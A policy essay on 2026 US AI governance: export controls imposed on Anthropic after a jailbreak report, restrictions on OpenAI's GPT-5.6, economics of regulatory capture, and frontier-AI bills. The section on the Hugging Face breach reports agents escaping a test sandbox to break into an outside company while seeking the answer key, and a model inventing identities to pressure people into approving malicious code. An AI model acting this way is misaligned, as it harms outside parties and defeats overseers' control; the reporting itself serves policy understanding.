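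Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both are doubtful grounds for a worldwide ban on access through an API. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

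The letter cited these powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, gave the public explanation on X, where he wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

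By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the government had overreacted. From what is public, the jailbreak looks like a poor reason for withdrawing a model, though officials may have had evidence they did not share.

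### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were under these controls. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

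The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied and said publicly that this should not become the long-term default.

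On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had cleared a wider release. A White House official objected to that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

The official was right that the law did not oblige OpenAI to agree. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic resisted a similar demand and lost its best models the same day. Any company watching this would have good reason to treat a request as an order. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

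### How a warning gives officials grounds to intervene

Anthropic's statement in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public made the government's later case much easier, because officials did not have to persuade anyone that an unprotected model of this kind was a threat. Anthropic's defence of selling Fable 5 depended on the safeguards, so a report that someone had got past them immediately raised the danger the company had described. Sacks used Anthropic's reputation against it, writing that a company that had always put safety first had now put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

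Officials then applied the same category to other developers. One told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, a source said the government had intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Altman had mocked Anthropic's restriction as marketing in April, but by June officials were limiting his company's launch, in one of the clearest cases of spillover in 2026.

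Officials set the standard by comparison with a product and published no score that a model had to reach. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although it had matched the April version of Mythos Preview in the British institute's main test. Classified tests may have shown a difference between the two models, or officials may have been less willing to withdraw a product that customers had been using for weeks. If neither explanation is right, officials' decisions seem to have followed Anthropic's label more closely than any public measurement.

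Amazon's report could have alarmed Bessent even if Anthropic had sold the model in April and published its test results instead of withholding it. But because Anthropic had held back earlier, the June release looked like a change of mind, and officials could ask what had changed. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins that the restricted launch of Mythos had "changed all of those conversations" about regulation, but he did not separate the effect of the restriction from that of the model's abilities.

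### The Pentagon dispute and suspicions about China

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another possible explanation. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out using them for mass surveillance inside the United States or to control autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. The government had never done this to an American company, and Anthropic challenged it in court. The case was still going in July, and a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on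 Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the export order, but an official acting on a grudge would deny it too. OpenAI's treatment better supports his claim. Altman sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting in mid-June, yet OpenAI still had to limit its launch the following week. The administration had also approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos only weeks earlier, which would be odd if it simply wanted to hurt Anthropic.

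Still, officials made a request of OpenAI after a month of meetings, while they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then a legal order. This may be partly because Fable 5 was already available to the public and GPT-5.6 was not. The quarrel probably made officials quicker to compel Anthropic, but it can't explain why they also wanted a say over OpenAI's model.

Suspicions about China are harder to dismiss. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the order came partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan repeat a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the approved 111, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export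 controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and a source close to the company says it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked.

A ban on foreigners makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could also use. But export law may have been the only power officials could use within a day. Concern about the jailbreak better explains why Fable 5 could return worldwide after Anthropic built a new classifier. Worry about China probably made officials ready to act, and Amazon's report probably determined when they did.

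If the worry about China was real, Anthropic's restricted release unexpectedly contributed to it. Unlike a company that sells to everyone, Anthropic had a list of trusted users for officials to inspect, so each new name on it could become a national security dispute.

### Discretion compared with a published rule

These interventions amount to the power to block a release, the highest step on the ladder of oversight. But the United States had no mandatory review, a lower step, to establish when blocking was justified.

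| Question | What happened in June 2026 | What a published rule could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Mythos level", without a public definition | A test that developers can run before launch |
| Equal treatment | A legal order for Anthropic, a request to OpenAI | The same duties for every developer above the threshold |
| Reasons | None in the first letter; some on X and through unnamed officials | Written findings that a developer can answer |
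| Appeal | Private talks or a lawsuit | A named reviewer and a deadline |
| Predictability | 90 minutes' notice; a list that Lutnick could change at any time | Fixed periods and conditions for lifting a ban |

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about most of these points in a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

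The department could publish a threshold without waiting for a new law. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing holding category for newly controlled technology, so every developer would know which capabilities concern the government. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

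Without such a rule, individual decisions can become one. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that this often happens when technology moves faster than rulemaking, and that a framework can form before anyone defines it. By July, developers could infer from the two cases that they should show a powerful model to officials, start with customers the government accepts, and wait for any objections to end. Nobody had held a public consultation on these steps.

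There is a good case for discretion in an emergency. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, a procedure requiring a month's notice would have been too slow to help. Rule-makers also can't list every danger in advance, and officials who act informally can reverse themselves quickly, as they did here in 18 days. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the episode by pointing to how much the government had done in two weeks.

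But speed doesn't require secrecy or unequal treatment. A law could let officials suspend a model at once, make them give written reasons within a few days, and end the suspension unless independent testers confirmed the danger. CAISI could have quickly checked whether older models found the same flaws. The delay also hurt defenders. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that it had taken the best models away from them, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

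### Whether control discourages disclosure

Harsh, unpredictable treatment could also make developers less willing to report danger. An anonymous lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought the results were wrong and the consequences severe. Chilson expected companies to spend their time competing for political favours.

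The invented figures from the signalling example show how this could affect a decision to withhold. A developer with a dangerous model gave up a net $10 million by withholding it and gained a reputation worth $30 million. Suppose a public warning also leads officials to delay the developer's later products, at a cost of $25 million. The developer would then give up $35 million to gain $30 million, so the announcement would no longer pay. It could instead release the model without the warning, or use it internally and say nothing.

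That result depends on officials singling out developers that give warnings. If every developer above a threshold faces the same $25 million delay, whatever it has said in public, a developer saves nothing by keeping quiet and again has its original incentive to withhold a model. Treating developers equally therefore protects openness about risks as well as fairness between competitors.

The June cases fell between these extremes. Officials limited GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had not declared it too dangerous for the public, so a developer could not count on avoiding restrictions by staying silent. But the only developer to receive a compulsory order had given the loudest warning.

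Large developers did not visibly become more secretive after the June order. Anthropic promised officials more information on 30 June, and in August OpenAI publicly warned about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Both companies were already closely watched and had staff who could negotiate in Washington. A smaller developer has less to gain from drawing attention to a worrying test result. If it keeps the result private, outsiders may never learn that the order contributed to that decision.

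## Why a developer that holds back may want its rivals bound

A developer that withholds a model can also lobby for a law that makes its rivals withhold theirs. In the release game, a developer that holds back alone gets a payoff of 1, but it gets 3 if its rival holds back too. A law that binds both raises the cautious developer's payoff by 2, even if that developer cares only about profit. The rival's payoff falls from 4 to 3, so the rival has a reason to oppose the law.

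Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed federal laws in June 2026. Long before then, economists had worked out how a company can profit from regulation of its own industry.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a large company can gain from a measure that raises costs across its industry, provided its competitors are hurt more. One example is a mandatory product standard that costs the leading company almost nothing but shuts others out.

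Suppose a testing rule costs the leading developer $5 million and its rival $20 million. The rival drops a product or raises its prices, and customers who bring in $10 million in profit move to the leader. The leader ends up $5 million better off and the rival $30 million worse off. Together the companies lose $25 million, so the rule is worth having only if it prevents more than $25 million of harm to everyone else.

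A developer that already tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones has an even stronger reason to want this rule. It already pays the 5, so the rule adds nothing to its costs and it gains the full 10.

Salop and Scheffman compare this strategy with a price war, in which a large company loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. The leader gains if the measure raises the price it can charge, at its current level of sales, by more than the measure raises the leader's average cost. If a rule adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2, the leader earns $1 more on each unit. If customers would rather go without than pay more, the price can't rise and the leader earns $1 less on each unit.

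The cost of testing an AI model is mostly fixed, because it doesn't depend on how many customers the model will have. A $10 million evaluation equals 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% for one that earns $50 million. A fixed cost adds little to the cost of each extra sale, so it helps the leader mainly by causing small companies to leave the market or never enter it.

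### Showing the government that a rule is affordable

A government that cares about the public would not adopt a costly rule just because one company wanted it. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, explains how such a company can still bring the rule about. His model works like this:

1. Two companies use a cheap technology that harms other people. A clean technology costs more, and the first company can use it more cheaply than the second.
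2. The companies know how much the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. It would require the technology if the cost were low, but it thinks a high cost too likely to take the risk.
3. The first company switches voluntarily and accepts any loss of profit.
4. The government infers that the cost is low and makes the clean technology compulsory. The first company then gains at the second's expense.

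The first company can't get this result just by telling the government that the clean technology is cheap, because it would profit from the rule even if the cost were high and so would make the same claim either way. Switching to the clean technology is more convincing because it is more expensive for a company with high costs.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled here, each company earns 100 while both use the harmful technology. If the clean technology costs one company nothing extra, that company can switch without losing profit, and the rule then raises its profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25. If the clean technology is expensive, switching alone cuts the company's profit to 56, and the rule later raises it to 127. The company then gives up 44 before the rule to gain 27 after it, so switching pays only if the later period matters at least 1.65 times as much as the earlier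 one.

When the future matters less than that, only a company with low costs switches, so the government can trust the signal. When it matters more, a company with high costs may switch too. Even an honest government that reasons correctly from what it sees may then impose a rule that does more harm than good.

Denicolò thinks the oil company Arco fits this pattern. Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's regulators to base their 1996 standards on it. It supported the new rules, which the industry association strongly opposed. The industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs.

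Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits Denicolò's model less well. It showed that a company with other models to sell could survive a nine-week delay, which is little evidence of what a permanent testing rule would cost. Claude Fable 5 was better evidence, because it was a commercial product with strong safeguards that interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. But the government in Denicolò's model already knows how much harm the old technology does and is unsure only about the cost of replacing it, while officials in 2026 also had to work out how dangerous the AI models were.

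### DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

Denicolò's other example is DuPont, the American chemical company that was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, and Smith (1998) describe in detail how DuPont went from fighting regulation to supporting it.

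| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. DuPont promises to stop making them if credible evidence shows a threat to health |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols |
| 1980 | DuPont helps found an industry alliance that opposes further controls |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
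| September 1986 | DuPont comes out in favour of international limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs altogether, days after a scientific panel finds ozone loss over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 |
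| 1992 | President George H. W. Bush moves the American deadline to the end of 1995 |

DuPont supported a treaty before governments signed one, but it did not promise to end its own production of CFCs until six months after the signing. Weeks before that promise, it had told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. DuPont therefore helped bring about the original treaty through its public support, whereas Denicolò's model requires a company to act first. The model fits the London agreement better, because DuPont's 1988 promise helped convince governments that industry could manage without CFCs.

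Even then, DuPont didn't consistently push for faster action. The Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions about regulation, records that in January 1990 the company warned Congress of "severe economic and social disruption" if the phase-out came by July 1996. A year later its executives were urging the government to speed up. Smith notes that DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, at the government's request, according to the company.

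Writers on the episode disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. The company said it had followed the science, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a poor business after the aerosol ban. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not buy expensive substitutes while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe also think the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules were necessary to the outcome.

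Patents on CFC substitutes are a more plausible motive for supporting the treaty than the expiry of patents on CFCs. Denicolò says the substitute patents gave DuPont substantial market power. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the United Nations Environment Programme, saying that the industry supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection. But Smith dates the expiry to the 1940s, which is much too early to explain a change in 1986.

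But DuPont did not have a replacement ready. According to Smith, it spent relatively little on substitute research until the treaty guaranteed a market. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away and that DuPont faced intense foreign competition in developing them.

Falkner (2005) argues that the companies that used CFCs, not just the producers, became more important as governments tightened the treaty. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining CFC market. DuPont had wanted regulation, but it couldn't control what legislators did next. Congress taxed windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute at the time.

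### What the two developers asked for in June 2026

OpenAI dated its proposal 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. Anthropic published its own about a week later, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei. The essay called Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic example of the evidence that AI's risks had become "undeniable". Amodei explained that Anthropic had previously supported disclosure laws because nobody knew which tests a stricter law should require. Now he wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic therefore used the model it had withheld to argue for binding law, although Amodei's argument is based on the model's abilities and doesn't mention the decision to withhold it.

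Anthropic (2026) gives the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the rival plan.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models? | Independent evaluators, and eventually perhaps a government agency | CAISI, before public release, with regular outside audits and assessments |
| Can the government block a release? | Yes, with several options for how | No; CAISI would only recommend changes |
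| Who is covered? | Companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | The developers of the "most capable" models, with thresholds to be set later |
| What about models used internally? | Risk reports must include any that are substantially riskier than those on sale | Outside assessors would examine highly capable ones |
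| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Federal law would override those on the same risks |

OpenAI was asking for mandatory review on the ladder of oversight, and Anthropic was asking for government power to block releases. The release game would predict this difference, since Anthropic had withheld its most capable model that spring while OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale. Both companies also asked the government to require much of what they were already doing. Anthropic already published system cards and risk assessments, and OpenAI gave models to CAISI.

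Anthropic's framework is more cautious than Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. The framework offers a range of approaches to the power to block and says policymakers could begin with a lighter one. It requires developers to hire evaluators regularly, but doesn't clearly say that an evaluator must finish before each new model goes on sale.

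OpenAI's plan has a different weakness. Compulsory evaluation would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI were underfunded, developers could face almost no effective check before release, even though evaluation would be nominally mandatory.

### Where the money went

A company's spending is better evidence of what it wants than a policy paper, which is cheap to publish. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing", but his sentence covers both the testing proposal and a separate plan for people who lose their jobs to AI. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* took the promise to apply to the jobs plan. The promise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would pay to get a testing law passed.

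Anthropic's earlier record is stronger evidence that it wants regulation. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei also says that Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. WIRED reported that the company has since pressed states for tougher rules because it no longer thinks transparency and self-reporting are enough. These actions are consistent with what Anthropic asked for in June, but a company that expected strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself would act the same way, so they don't establish why Anthropic wants the law.

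OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with the political spending of its president, Greg Brockman. He was an early large donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. The fund ran advertisements against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's disclosure law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI's June blueprint praised that law as part of a "meaningful consensus" and a foundation for federal legislation. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wanted, but they fit the company's request to override state laws much better than its request for compulsory testing.

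### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of attempting this by using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The company's June thresholds would also spare most start-ups. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the revenue threshold. WIRED countered that a few promising ones arguably could, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. Under Anthropic's proposal, a well-funded newcomer could also cross the $1 billion threshold for research spending before it had any customers. It would then have the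 same duties as Anthropic, but less income and experience.

Developers of open-weight models would face a bigger problem. Anthropic wants an agency to have the power, in extreme cases, to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Evaluators would also judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so a closed model could pass a test that an equally capable open model fails, because users can remove the open model's safeguards. The open model may in fact be more dangerous, but closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from that result either way.

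OpenAI's plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This is a reasonable precaution for a government, but it would give companies with the staff and contacts to get evaluated early an advantage in winning federal contracts.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for giving far more detail on overriding state law than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the federal system would need. If Congress passed only the parts that were ready, developers could be free of state rules years before the federal system was in place.

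CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirror what companies already do have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. Successful lobbying could explain this pattern. But legislators may also have preferred the modest bills because companies' existing practices showed they could comply, which is the kind of inference the government makes in Denicolò's model.

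### When a self-interested request is still a good one

A company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good for society. In the numerical example, the leader gains 5 whether the rule prevents 10 of harm or 100, but society is worse off with the rule in the first case and much better off in the second. Legislators who rejected the rule because the leader would profit would reject it even when it benefits society.

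The phase-out of CFCs is the best precedent for this reply. DuPont stood to make money from it, and *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which environmentalists seek out and recruit companies that would gain from a rule.

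Independent scientists could measure the ozone layer, so nobody had to rely on DuPont's word about the harm. By contrast, much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that want the rules, and outsiders can only partly check it. This makes it easier for a developer to win a rule whose burdens outweigh its benefits, and makes independent testing the most valuable part of either proposal.

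The details of a bill are a better guide to whose interests it serves than its sponsor's motives are. A useful test is whether the rule would ever stop the sponsor from doing something it wants to do. Anthropic's request for a power to block releases is some evidence of good faith, because that power could block one of its own launches. OpenAI's deadline clause would protect its own release schedule, but it would also protect a small developer from an agency that never replied.

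Rules that apply only above a revenue or spending threshold spare small companies the costs, but they also exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, and the government could pay for its tests so that the rule didn't drive it out of business. Anthropic concedes that a capability threshold may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

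For open-weight models, evaluators could ask how much a new release adds to what people can already download. If equally capable weights are freely available, blocking another set would do little to protect the public and mainly help companies that sell closed models. If the new model can do something dangerous that no public model can, the case for blocking it is strong, even if closed competitors benefit.

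Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they judge. Anthropic warns against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient one, and suggests that an agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random. It also wants equal standards for equally capable models and a quick appeal to the courts. Within days of the proposal, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without providing either of these protections.

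A bill's treatment of state laws may be its easiest provision to check. If the bill cancels those laws on the day it passes but leaves the federal tests for later, developers benefit immediately, but the tests meant to benefit the public may never happen. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until CAISI or another body has the staff, methods and legal authority to do the testing.

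## Whether restraint, incidents or voters moved legislators

In the five months after Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a testing law in June 2026, members of Congress put forward several proposals for binding rules, some of which would let the government stop a release. During the same months, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computer systems, and the parties fought an election in which many voters said AI mattered to them. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was therefore one of several things that could have moved legislators.

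### The main federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. On 23 July they introduced its safety rules as a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, also from opposite parties, followed with the American AI Security Act on 10 November.

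Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a draft bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September, but *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms that aides and a lobbyist had described.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Senate draft |
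|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for companies that spend and earn more | A system that cost over $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year | Release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified one | The most advanced capabilities |
| Main duty | Publish risk assessments and report incidents; larger developers also publish safety plans and undergo audits | Keep the ability to slow or shut down the system, and report incidents within 15 days | Give the NSA the model and details of its training, safety tests and planned release | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
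| Reviewer | Licensed independent organisations | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | The NSA, for 30 days and possibly 30 more | Still in dispute |
| Power to block | The commerce secretary can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | The department can order a slowdown or shutdown | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | The government can block a release, and the developer can go to court |
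| State laws | No new state duties on the same subjects | None reported | None reported | Overridden |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed structure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its top tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Each would have to retain an independent organisation to assess continuously whether, with its safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A reviewer that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written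 one.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring permission before every release, with one large exception. According to MeriTalk, a developer may release its model if the government fails to finish the review in time. A staff shortage could therefore leave models unchecked, as it could under a similar clause in OpenAI's June proposal.

None of these proposals had become law by 1 December, and reports up to that date mention no vote in either chamber. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote. Instead, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version on 19 November. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require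 audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and the American AI Security Act had gone to two other committees. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

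A related Senate bill did reach the floor. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave companies in charge of using it. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode is little evidence of how the other 98 senators would have voted.

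### The state laws

California and New York enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers in 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act copied some of California's provisions almost word for word. Legislators had therefore written much of the federal disclosure language before the events of 2026.

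Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the Illinois bill passed in the few weeks before the Great American AI Act came out, which was after the Mythos announcement but well before the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Mythos could therefore have been a cause. But the Illinois law has the same disclosure rules as California's, and Anthropic supported it, so California's example and Anthropic's lobbying may explain why it passed. Bullock doubts that the audits will be strict, because developers pay their own auditors and the law gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed audit rules.

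By contrast, a Utah bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. The bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, had cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Less than four months later, the White House issued its executive order on testing frontier models. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Great American AI Act would have seemed out of place before this change of course.

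The White House offers a better before-and-after comparison than Utah and Illinois, because the same officials changed their position on Mythos within months. The two states differ in party control, with Republicans running Utah and Democrats running Illinois. Whatever changed the White House officials' minds also made it easier for Republicans in Congress to support a federal safety bill.

### The Hugging Face breach

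In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Lieu's opinion article *AI is already too powerful* (2026) described the models' behaviour as an attempt to find the answer key to the test. The evaluator METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. On either account, the models attacked a company outside the test while pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set.

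Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had got into outside systems during tests, and Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing company. The UK AI Security Institute said that a Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, covers these cases and quotes Lieu as saying that unauthorised hacks made it urgent to pass his bill that year.

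Nobody is known to have been injured in these incidents, and the damage appears to have been far below the $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe. If the incidents influenced Congress, they did so as warnings about what could happen, much as the Mythos announcement had in April. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's claim about its own model partly on trust, whereas Hugging Face was a separate company that had actually been attacked.

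### Dates and sponsors' reasons

A cause has to come before its effect, so the dates rule out some explanations. Sponsors' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a politician may write a bill for one reason and give another in public.

| Proposal | First public date | Reason given | Event too late to have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 4 June | Mythos's cyber capabilities, according to Bullock's account of Trahan | The breach |
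| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | The breach, among others | The election result |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The breach and the Commerce Department's June order | The election result |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | The breach | The election result |
| Senate draft | 11 September | Biological and nuclear threats | The election result |
| American AI Security Act | 18 September | Voluntary tests are not enough | The election result |

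The best evidence that Mythos influenced a legislator concerns Trahan. Bullock reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws, and that Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities motivated her to join him. Politico's *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*, a profile published before the announcement, describes Obernolte as already drafting a bill that might include safety checks on advanced models. So Mythos seems to have brought him a partner for a bill that was already under way. But Trahan's stated reason was the model's abilities, not Anthropic's decision to withhold it, and the same difficulty arose with the June executive order.

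The breach clearly affected how members promoted the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that a system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", and called it exactly the kind of incident that companies should not keep secret. But there was very little time to write new provisions in response, because the copy published as the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, one day after OpenAI's disclosure.

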